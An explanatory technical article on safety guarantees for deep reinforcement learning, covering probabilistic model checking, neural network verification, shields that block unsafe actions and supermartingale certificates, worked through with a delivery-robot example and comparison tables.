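# Safety guarantees for deep reinforcement learning from logical verification, probabilistic reasoning and neural networks combined

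## The three ingredients and why each falls short alone

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make sequences of decisions. The network receives a description of its situation and returns an action. The action leads to a new situation and produces a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total future reward. Engineers have used it to train networks that play video games, steer drones and control the whole body of a humanoid robot.

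Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning algorithms optimise task performance but do not guarantee that a policy respects safety constraints, either during training or after deployment. In this field, a safety guarantee is a statement that a system will avoid certain bad situations, or will enter them with at most some small probability, together with a supporting proof or calculation and its assumptions.

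To obtain such guarantees, researchers combine three methods. Symbolic verification proves statements about a mathematical model, probabilistic reasoning quantifies the chance of failure, and neural networks handle inputs, such as camera images, that are far too numerous to list. A small example shows where each falls short.

### A robot, a hall and a doorway

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action available there. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters.

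Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a hall and then pass through a busy doorway, moving either fast or slowly at each time step. The MDP has four states: hall, doorway, delivered and crashed. In the hall, a slow step never causes a crash. It reaches the doorway with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. A fast step reaches the doorway with probability 0.95 and crashes with probability 0.05. Lingering in the doorway is risky because people keep walking past. A fast step there gets the robot through with probability 0.98 and crashes with probability 0.02. A slow step gets it through with probability 0.19, crashes with probability 0.01, and leaves it in the doorway with probability 0.80.

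A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. When there are only a few states, a small table can store the rule. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network that computes the action from numbers describing the state. The policy and environment form a closed loop because each action changes the environment, which determines the policy's next input. The network's inputs therefore depend on its earlier outputs, unlike those of a network that sorts a fixed set of photographs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can therefore be robust at every time step and still violate its safety requirement, because small errors compound over a long run.

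Risk accumulates over a run even when nothing goes wrong with the policy. If each step carries a 1% chance of a crash, the robot crashes in about 63% of 100-step runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per step, it still crashes in about 9.5% of them. Keeping the total risk to 1% requires a risk per step of about 0.01%, which is hard to establish by observing the robot drive.

### Stating the requirement and computing the risk

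Before a computer can check a requirement, words like "never" and "until" need exact meanings, which temporal logic supplies. In the notation that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, F crash ("eventually") holds for a run in which the robot crashes at some point, and G ¬crash ("always not") holds for a run in which it never does. F≤100 crash holds if the robot crashes within the first 100 steps, and ¬crash U delivered ("until") holds if the robot makes a delivery without crashing first. A single formula can combine several requirements. For example, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives one for an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

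For systems that involve chance, the logic puts a probability bound on such a formula. For example, P≤0.03 [F crash] means that the probability of ever crashing is at most 3%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call this limit on the probability of reaching a bad state the safety threshold. The standard verification problem for an MDP is to check whether the bound holds under every possible policy, while strategy synthesis searches for one policy that meets it. With a trained network, the policy already exists, and the problem is to determine its risk.

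Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has just one set of probabilities for what comes next. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. Then x(s) = 1 if s is bad, x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state, and for every other state

x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′),

where π(s) is the action that the policy picks in s, P is the transition function, and the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the risk now is the average of the risks one step later. The zeros need separate treatment. A robot parked forever in a safe corner gives the equation x = x, which any number solves, so a model checker first searches the graph of states for those that cannot reach trouble. To find the safest policy rather than assess a given one, the checker takes the minimum of the right-hand side over all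 actions, and the maximum gives the most dangerous policy.

For the robot in the doorway, moving fast gives x = 0.02. Moving slowly gives x = 0.01 + 0.80x, so 0.20x = 0.01 and x = 0.05. In the hall, moving slowly gives x = 0.5x + 0.5d, where d is the risk from the doorway. This simplifies to x = d, so crossing slowly takes longer but adds no risk. Moving fast in the hall gives x = 0.05 + 0.95d. The table also shows the mean total reward if a delivery earns 10 points, a crash loses 10 and every step loses 1.

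| In the hall | In the doorway | Chance of a crash | Mean total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | fast | 2% | 6.60 |
| slow | slow | 5% | 2.00 |
| fast | fast | 6.9% | 6.67 |
| fast | slow | 9.75% | 2.30 |

With a safety threshold of 3%, only the first policy is acceptable. A perfect training algorithm would still return the third, which earns slightly more and crashes more than three times as often. Doubling the crash penalty would put the first policy ahead (6.40 against 5.98), but an engineer would have to know how large a penalty corresponds to 3%. That depends on probabilities that reinforcement learning does not normally use. Real training also does not reliably find the best policy.

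Real models are too large to solve by hand. Linear programming solves the equations exactly in polynomial time, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) it often falls behind other methods once a system has more than a few thousand states. Most tools instead use value iteration, which starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 elsewhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. For the slow policy in the doorway, the successive values are 0.01, 0.018, 0.0244, 0.0295 and 0.0336, rising toward 0.05. After n rounds the value is exactly the chance of a crash within n steps, so the method is exact for a requirement with a step limit. For the chance of ever crashing, it approaches the answer from below. A tool that stopped after the fourth round would report a risk just under 3% for a policy whose true risk is 5%. Until the mid-2010s,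 popular model checkers computed only this lower bound and had no sound rule for when to stop. Newer variants also compute an upper bound, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) obtains both bounds with little extra computation while the ordinary iteration runs.

A second limitation is that the result is exact only for the model, which an engineer has to supply. If people in the real doorway are less attentive than the engineer assumed, and a fast step there crashes with probability 0.04, the "2%" policy crashes in 4% of runs, and more computation on the old model cannot reveal the error.

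### State explosion

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that a simple reachability requirement can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the MDP itself can be very large. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, models a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, the MDP has 90 states. The full game, with four trees of four pieces each, has around 22,500. Similarly, a robot on a floor of 100 squares has 100 possible positions, but adding three people who walk about on the same floor gives 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations. Each further person multiplies the count by 100. This growth is called state explosion, and *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026)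 reports that checkers slow down badly once the model no longer fits into memory. The usual remedy is to merge states that behave identically, which leaves the probability of every temporal-logic formula unchanged but helps only when the model contains such states.

A greyscale camera image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 levels of grey, has 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a list of the rest. A model checker requires that list, along with the probability that any one image will follow another.

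### What neural networks add, and what they make hard

A neural network does not need the list, because it computes a few output numbers from the 7,056 pixel values by a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, and so gives some output even for images that never occurred in training. Networks can fill four roles in a system like the robot's. As the policy, a network picks the action. As a world model, it predicts what the environment will do next, and can be used in place of transition probabilities that nobody has written down. As perception, it translates an image into a state such as "hall" or "doorway". As a certificate, it is a function over states whose properties, once checked, prove that the system meets its specification.

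Each component has to be verified in the role it plays. If a perception network always mistakes the doorway for the hall, the safest policy in the table moves slowly in the doorway, and the risk rises from 2% to 5% even though the policy has not changed. Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that learned certificates shift the burden of verification to another network rather than removing it.

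Verifying a network f means determining whether any input x in a region X produces an output f(x) in a set Y of forbidden outputs. For the robot, X might contain all distance readings within two centimetres of a reading taken with an obstacle straight ahead, and Y all outputs that rank "fast" above "slow". Testing can show that a bad input exists by finding one, but showing that none exists requires an argument about infinitely many inputs.

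The question is NP-hard for ReLU networks, the most common type. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a clear version of the hardness proof, which turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied. No known algorithm solves every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

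A 3SAT puzzle can be encoded as a ReLU network, with true as 1 and false as 0. "Not a" is 1 − a, and a single ReLU unit computes "or": 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The results for k clauses sum to k exactly when every clause holds. Since network inputs can be any real numbers, each input also needs a guard, ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) − ½, which is zero only if a is 0 or 1. If an output counts as forbidden when all guards are zero and the sum is k, then some input produces a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Katz and colleagues published the original argument in 2017, but their guard accepted every number between 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed this and a gap in the other half of the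 proof.

Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of ReLU unit states. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, although many may be impossible for a given region of inputs.

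Simplifying the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the hardness to extremely narrow networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that practical running times depend on heuristics, on special architectures or on training methods that keep verification easy. These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every network (unless P equals NP), but they don't establish how hard a particular trained policy is to verify.

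Policies with memory are harder to verify. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, and Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether some input sequence, however long, pushes such a network's output above one half.

### Three claims about safety

Verifying the network would still not make the robot safe, because it checks only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and distinguish it from multi-step verification, which covers the closed loop. Choosing the safest action at each step can make the whole run less safe. For example, a robot that always takes the action with the smaller immediate risk of a crash moves slowly in both the hall and the doorway. Every decision passes the one-step test, but the robot crashes in 5% of runs. A robot that accepts the larger immediate risk in the doorway to get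 out of it crashes in 2%.

Absolute safety over a whole run means that no possible run from the starting state reaches a bad state. This is the natural requirement when the environment is predictable. No policy meets it in the robot's world, since even the best one crashes in 2% of runs, and Heck and colleagues observe that absolute safety is unattainable in many settings.

The remaining option is to guarantee safety with a stated probability, which is harder to enforce one action at a time than it looks. If the robot's risk threshold is relaxed to 7%, it can move fast in the hall provided it also moves fast in the doorway (6.9%), or move slowly in the doorway provided it crossed the hall slowly (5%). A supervisor that approves any action found in some acceptable policy will also let the robot move fast in the hall and then slowly in the doorway, which carries a 9.75% risk. Whether an action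 is tolerable therefore depends on what the robot did before, or would have done elsewhere. The guarantee must also specify the length of the run, because a 2% risk per delivery compounds to about 64% over fifty deliveries.

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning bounds the expected cost rather than the probability of staying safe throughout. One formulation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits discounted. Mestres and colleagues point out that such limits are not equivalent to a bound on the probability of staying safe. Without discounting, a robot that enters an unsafe zone in 1% of runs and stays for 50 steps averages half an unsafe step per run, and so does a robot that enters it in 50% of runs for a single step. The second robot is 50 times as likely to enter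 the zone. With discounting, even a policy that is certain to enter an unsafe state can satisfy the limit. If the discount factor is 0.99, a single visit at step 500 counts for less than 0.007, which is within a limit of 0.01.

A probability can also describe the evidence instead of the robot's behavior. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their training method keeps violations of the safety constraint within a bound. The randomness here comes from the sample runs the algorithm uses to estimate its next update. A guarantee that rests on samples needs two separate statements, such as "at most 2% of runs end in a crash" and "this bound is correct with 99% confidence."

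Research that combines the three ingredients produces evidence of very different strength. Theorems about certificates and about shields, which block or replace a policy's unsafe actions, hold for every system that satisfies their assumptions. Proofs computed by model checkers, network verifiers and programs that analyse neural controllers in continuous spaces each cover one trained network in one model. Estimates from samples give a bound with a confidence level and don't require a complete model. Training experiments in grid worlds, simulated robots and Atari games measure how often policies fail, and case studies with cameras and physical machines test whether the assumptions hold outside the simulator. Work on open-ended agents and language models consists mainly of position papers, which rely on argument.

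## Theorems about shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Its designer needs a model of the environment but does not have to analyse the policy, so a theorem about a shield can cover every policy, including a partly trained neural network with millions of weights.

### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds shields for requirements that must never be violated. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank with an inlet valve that a controller opens and closes. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. Nobody knows how the heater's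 energy use depends on the water level, so reinforcement learning has to find an energy-efficient way to run the valve.

The construction starts from two automata, which are finite graphs of states and transitions. The first encodes the specification by tracking how long the valve has held its setting and moving to an error state when the controller breaks a rule. The second is an abstraction of the tank. It tracks the water level and includes every change of level that the flow rates permit, without assigning probabilities to them.

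Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. In each round the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the controller then picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state. To solve the game, a program first marks the error state as lost. It then marks every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to avoid a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions that lead to a state in this region.

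In the tank, the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres while nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. A monitor that intervened only at 99 would be too late to prevent this. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

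Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It is correct because every winning state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another winning state. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far, there would be a positive probability of violating the specification after that action, whatever the agent did next. The interference is minimal relative to the abstraction, since the real environment may be more benign.

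Heck and colleagues restate these properties in terms of whole policies. A shield is safe if it turns every policy into a safe one, and permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. When the safety threshold is zero, the classical shield is both. A policy's total risk is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each way a run can unfold, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The shield can therefore check each branch separately, without information about what the policy would do on the others.

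A shield can list the allowed actions before the agent chooses, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. Correction also works on a network that is already trained. A correcting shield must stay in place after deployment, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions that the shield replaced during training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even penalising the agent for these proposals does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

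No classical shield exists for the delivery robot in the hall, because even its safest policy sometimes crashes. The winning region contains only the state "delivered".

### The delta-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that accepts some risk. For each action a in a state, a model checker computes val(a), the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Let optval be the smallest of these values in that state. The shield allows a if

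δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 all of them do. At δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could leave the agent with nothing to do.

However, val(a) is calculated on the assumption that later behaviour is safe, and the shield does not enforce this. In the robot's doorway, a fast step has a value of 0.02. A slow step followed by a fast one has a value of 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.026. This is less than twice the value of the fast step, so a delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the slow step. It is also below the robot's safety threshold of 3%. If the robot is still in the doorway afterwards, the slow step's value is again 0.026, and the shield allows another. A robot that always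 moves slowly therefore crashes in 5% of runs, and the shield never intervenes.

Heck and colleagues give an example in which a run passes through three states without repeating any. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. In the third, the only action carries a risk of 0.1. The smallest achievable total risk is therefore 0.1. One risky action in the first two states raises it to 0.19, and two raise it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. At each of these two states, the delta-shield compares 0.19 with 0.1 and, at δ = 0.5, allows the risky action, so the total risk can reach 0.271 even though the limit is 0.1.

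With a limit of 0.2, either risky action would be acceptable alone, but taking both would exceed the limit. The delta-shield has no memory, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability. They describe a stricter test that calculates the risk of each action as if the agent then behaved as dangerously as possible, and allows the action only if this risk stays below a fixed limit. They warn that such a shield may leave the agent with no allowed action. This happens to the robot in the hall, where the worst possible behaviour gives a risk of about 7.4% after a slow step and 9.75% after a fast step. Both exceed the 3% limit, so the shield blocks both steps.

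No choice of δ solves the problem for every MDP. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the delta-shield allows an action that no safe policy could include, and another in which it blocks an action even though no policy can exceed the threshold. Needless blocking is common because optval is zero wherever a risk-free action exists, and the test then rejects any action that carries risk.

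The delta-shield's main contribution was to make shielding work on larger models. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the risk of being caught depends on the positions of the player and the ghosts but not on which dots remain. Leaving out the dots shrinks one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Jansen and colleagues then computed the shield separately for each state, looked only ten steps ahead, and analyzed each ghost individually before combining the probabilities. This left many models of about a million states each. The largest maze, with four ghosts, took about 270,000 model-checking runs and about six hours on one processor core.

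These shortcuts weaken the guarantee further. It covers only the next ten steps, and the authors report that a shield with this horizon could not keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Treating the ghosts separately can also understate the risk. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player can escape either one alone but not both.

### Why no shield can be both safe and permissive

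Heck and colleagues prove that the conflict between safety and permissiveness affects every shield when the safety threshold is strictly between 0 and 1. In their five-state counterexample, a robot enters a left or a right room, each with probability 0.5. In both rooms, a careful action leads to the exit and a reckless one leads to a crash. The safety threshold is 0.5.

| In the left room | In the right room | Chance of a crash | Safe? |
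|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield is both safe and permissive. When the robot proposes the reckless action in the left room, the shield has to allow it, or it would interfere with the safe policy that is reckless only there. For the same reason, it has to allow the reckless action in the right room. But then the shield also leaves unchanged the policy that is reckless in both rooms, and that policy crashes in every run. So the shield is not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

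Giving the shield more memory would not help. Heck and colleagues already define a shield as a function of the proposed choice and the full history, including the probabilities with which the policy chose among its actions. In the left room, this history is the same whatever the policy would have done in the right room. The risk depends on the whole tree of possible runs, but the shield has information about only one path through it.

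The argument extends to any other threshold ν between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2, and suppose the first step instead leads to each room with probability x, straight to a crash with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the exit. One reckless choice then gives a risk of exactly ν, and two give ν + x.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield has no information about the branches that a run did not take, so its designer must make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues work out the two extreme assumptions.

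The optimistic shield treats the agent as if it acted as safely as possible on every other branch. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk. Each step adds

(probability of the path so far) × (val of the chosen action − smallest achievable risk in that state).

The allowance is the safety threshold minus the smallest achievable risk at the start. The optimistic shield lets the policy choose any action while the total incurred risk stays within the allowance, and switches to the safest actions when a choice would exceed it. The shield is permissive because a safe policy's incurred risk never exceeds the allowance on any path. Its safety guarantee is weak because it ensures only that the choices on the path so far fit some safe policy. In the two-room example, a reckless action in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, which is just within the allowance. The shield therefore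 allows the policy that always crashes.

The shield fails less severely for the delivery robot. With a threshold of 3%, the allowance is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. Each slow step in the doorway uses up 0.006 times the probability of the path so far. If the robot crosses the hall in one slow step, as it does in half of all runs, the shield allows four slow steps in the doorway and blocks the fifth. If the crossing takes longer, the path is less probable, the total never reaches 0.01, and the shield never intervenes. A robot that always moves slowly therefore has a risk of about 4.4%, above the threshold.

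The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst ones, and allows riskier actions only once this total is large enough. The shield is always safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it blocks a choice only if the choices up to that point still fit some unsafe policy. In the two rooms, it never allows a reckless action. In the doorway, it stops a robot that would take one slow step and then a fast one, although that policy's risk is only 2.6%.

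A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the reckless action only on the left, and another only on the right. A third kind allows it with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. All saturated shields allow at least as much as the pessimistic shield. Together, they allow exactly what the optimistic shield allows, which is why the optimistic shield is unsafe.

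Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that some policy can meet, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and provides no algorithm. In practice, they approximate one from a log of what an agent did. The procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. For each choice in the log, it computes the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed that choice too, and adds the choice if this risk stays within the threshold, so every intermediate shield is safe. The order of the log matters because allowing a risky but useless choice early can rule out a useful one later.

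The same procedure can run while the agent is operating, provided the shield changes only between runs. In the two-room example, a shield that updated at every step would allow reckless behaviour in whichever room the robot entered, because the risk in that room fits within the threshold. The robot would then always crash.

The researchers tested these shields on four models with between 15 and 87,000 states: a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries. They ran a greedy agent, a timid agent and a random agent on each model, with three safety thresholds. The table shows the results for the greedy agent in the smaller drone model (1,859 states). Without a shield, this agent reaches a bad state in 24% of runs. Each cell gives the risk with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

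| Shield | Threshold 1% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% |
| Delta-shield with a fixed margin | 0.1%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% |
| Optimistic | 16.1%, 59% | 23.4%, 81% | 24.2%, 100% |
| Built from a log | 1.0%, 22% | 5.0%, 26% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Built during use | 0.9%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% | 16.0%, 54% |
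| Built from a log, without memory | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% | 5.4%, 24% |

The delta-shield here limits extra risk by a fixed amount instead of by a factor, since the original version blocks all risk in these models. This modified shield tended to act either like no shield or like the strictest one, and it exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. The pessimistic shield was safe but gained almost nothing over allowing only the safest actions. The constructed shields stayed within the threshold and were usually the most permissive of the safe shields, though the gain was slight at a threshold of 1%.

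Memory usually helped, but in the power-management model with a threshold of 20%, the memoryless shield allowed every choice of the random agent, while the shield built from full histories allowed 84%. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, so the log gives a history-based shield little data on each one. The constructed shields used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory and answered at least 700 queries per second at the standard run length of 50 steps. The log contained a million steps, but 40,000 were usually enough to come close to the final result.

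### Letting the agent budget its risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid guessing about the other branches by making the agent commit itself in advance. They add a number q to each state, which serves as a budget: the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still run from there. The budget at the start equals the safety threshold. At every step, the agent picks an action and also announces a budget q′ for each possible next state s′. The shield accepts the combination if

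Σ P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

and if no state receives less than its smallest achievable risk. A bad state always needs a budget of 1. The agent may also randomise among actions, in which case the average budget over all of them must be at most q.

With a threshold of 3%, the robot starts in the hall with q = 0.03. Suppose it moves slowly and assigns an allowed risk of 0.03 to both the hall and the doorway. Once in the doorway, it can take a slow step if 0.01 + 0.80 × q′ ≤ 0.03, so the allowed risk for staying there is at most 0.025. If it does stay there, it has to move fast next, because another slow step would need at least 0.026. Its total risk is 2.6%. The robot could instead assign 0.04 to the doorway and 0.02 to the hall. This allows four slow steps in the doorway, but if the robot is still in the hall after its first step, it has to follow the safest policy from then on.

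The safety proof uses induction on the number of steps. An agent in a safe state has no chance of reaching a bad one within zero steps, so its chance of failure is at most the current budget q. If the chance of failure within n steps is at most the budget in every state, then the chance within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which the shield keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for every n, and so for the whole run. It applies to every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP, whether or not it has been trained.

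The shield requires the smallest achievable risk in each state, or a slight overestimate, so the method uses a variant of value iteration that also computes an upper bound. In every non-bad state, some action must have an average next upper bound no higher than the current one, which ensures that the agent always has an acceptable option.

They prove in their second theorem that if the shield uses the exact smallest risks, the best policy under it earns as much reward as the best safe policy of the original MDP. If the shield uses overestimates instead, the reward approaches this optimum as the error shrinks, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold. The shield rules out no safe policy, because an agent can always announce that policy's true risks as its budgets.

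This may look like the safe and permissive shield that Heck and colleagues proved impossible. In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. To be reckless in either room, it has to assign 1 to that room and therefore 0 to the other, so no assignment permits recklessness in both. The robot can still follow each of the three safe policies in the table.

The two results are compatible because the shields receive different information. The impossibility theorem covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. In the other result, the agent also tells the shield how much risk it reserves for each branch, before anyone knows which branch the run will take. When the robot enters the right room, its budget therefore reflects how much risk it reserved for the left room.

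However, this shield cannot be added directly to an existing policy, because a network trained in the ordinary way outputs actions but no budgets. An engineer would have to retrain it in the enlarged MDP or compute its risk in every state, which amounts to verifying the policy. The enlarged MDP also has a continuous budget in every state and more complicated actions, which may slow down learning. The optimality theorem concerns the best policy that exists under the shield, but a training algorithm may find a worse one. The authors report that the shielded agent stayed within its threshold throughout their training experiments, which used safety models with up to about 100,000 states.

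### What the theorems assume

All of these theorems need a correct model of the part of the environment that matters for safety. The classical shield needs the least, since its abstraction only has to include everything that can happen, not how likely it is. If the abstraction leaves out a possible event, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the inlet of the water tank can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have received 9 more.

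Shields that allow some risk need the right probabilities. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observed play, and they look only ten steps ahead, partly because model errors accumulate. Heck and colleagues assume that the whole MDP is known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require only its safety-relevant part, but call even this a strong assumption. Other shields, including the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn the model from data, so their guarantees also depend on the samples.

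The theorems also need a finite model, so an engineer has to divide a continuous world into finitely many cases. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car drives around a block. The shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees, which gives a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels leave it room to turn away. The proof assumes such facts, and someone has to establish them separately for each machine.

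Finally, the shield needs accurate information about which state of its model the system is in. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the Atari game Seaquest, the neural network received only images of the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the game simulator. A robot with a camera would have to estimate such quantities from its images, and the theorems do not cover errors in those estimates.

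## Theorems about certificates that bound the risk

A certificate does not need the finite list of states that shields and model checkers work on. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, and the proof consists of a few inequalities that compare this number with its average one step later. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, gives Lyapunov functions as the classic case. Control engineers use these energy-like functions to prove that a system settles at a resting point, because the value falls along every path until it reaches its minimum there. When the system involves chance, an unlucky step can raise the value, so a supermartingale only has to avoid rising on average. Abate notes that certificates may ease state explosion because they don't require a finite abstraction, but the difficulty then lies in finding the function.

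Most of the theorems take the policy as fixed, so they concern Markov chains, possibly with infinitely many states.

### The risk bound

To prove safety, V has to meet four conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(s) ≥ K in every bad state, for some number K greater than 1.
- In every other state, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(s).

The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most 1/K. The proof freezes each run when it enters a bad state. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and never rises, so after n steps it is still at most 1. If q is the share of runs that have reached a bad state by then, those runs contribute at least K · q to the average and the others contribute at least 0, so K · q ≤ 1. This holds for every n, and therefore for runs of unlimited length.

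Take a walker on a staircase with no top or bottom, who steps down with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2. Five steps above the starting point there is a hazard. Let x be the height above the start and V(x) = 4ˣ. The expected next value is

0.8 · 4ˣ⁻¹ + 0.2 · 4ˣ⁺¹ = (0.2 + 0.8) · 4ˣ = 4ˣ,

so V does not rise on average. It is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the hazard, which proves that the chance of ever rising five steps is at most 1/1024. One line of algebra has covered infinitely many states. In this case the bound is also the exact risk.

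If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the same function fails because its expected next value, (0.7/4 + 0.3 · 4) · 4ˣ = 1.375 · 4ˣ, is higher than its current value. Yet the true risk is only (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%, so a failed certificate is not evidence of danger. The function 2ˣ satisfies the conditions, since 0.7/2 + 0.3 · 2 = 0.95, but it only proves that the risk is at most 1/32, or about 3.1%. Proving a risk below 3% would require a better function, such as (7/3)ˣ, which gives the exact risk.

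For safety requirements, if the true risk is at most some number, then some function V proves it. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) restates this standard result for finite, infinite and continuous state spaces. The risk itself is such a V, and for a finite model, a model checker finds it by solving equations. A certificate only has to satisfy the corresponding inequalities, so it can overestimate the risk.

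The test also detects value iteration that stopped too early. For the slow policy in the delivery robot's doorway, the fourth round gives a risk estimate of 0.0295, which fails the test because the expected next value is higher, at 0.0336. The true risk of 0.05 passes.

### Families of models

The proof for the walker depends on the figure of 0.2 being correct. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, extend certificates to families of models in which the transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. They add the parameters to the state, where their values never change, and look for one function V(x, u) that satisfies the inequalities for every state x and every parameter value u in a given range. They prove that the enlarged model meets a requirement exactly when the whole family does, whether the requirement concerns one well-chosen policy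 or every possible policy.

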